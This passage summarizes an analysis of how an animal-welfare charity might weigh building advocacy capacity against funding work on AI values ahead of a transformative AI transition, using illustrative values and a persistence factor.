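If the transition only dilutes earlier effects, building a movement can be worth more than an immediate improvement, even if the movement loses most of its share of influence. In the charity's example, the training is worth nothing if the transition is a reset and 5G if the advocates keep a tenth of their share. A charity that funds training should therefore have some reason to expect advocates to keep their influence, such as their holding investments, legal rights or positions in institutions that are likely to last. Hazo thinks short timelines count against building capacity, while Lizka and West consider flexible capacity one of the few things that may stay useful.

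Work on AI values comes out ahead only if its effect survives and the stakes are high. If the charity spent its money on AI values instead of training, and the effect shrank to about 6% through post-training and three replacements of the model, the project would be worth a little over 3G. The stakes would have to grow about 46-fold before it was worth more than the law. If f were 0, the project would be worthless at any stakes, and high stakes would be a reason to avoid it if f were negative.

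Lizka and West think such work may be valuable for people well placed to do it, but they wouldn't move resources to it from other promising projects without a better case that its effects would be both lasting and good. They prefer general values to specific rules about hens because they expect farming to become uneconomic. The animals that remain after a transition may then be mostly wild ones that people keep for sentimental or moral reasons. A rule about cages wouldn't help those animals, but a broader concern for sentient beings might affect whether people take wildlife to other planets.
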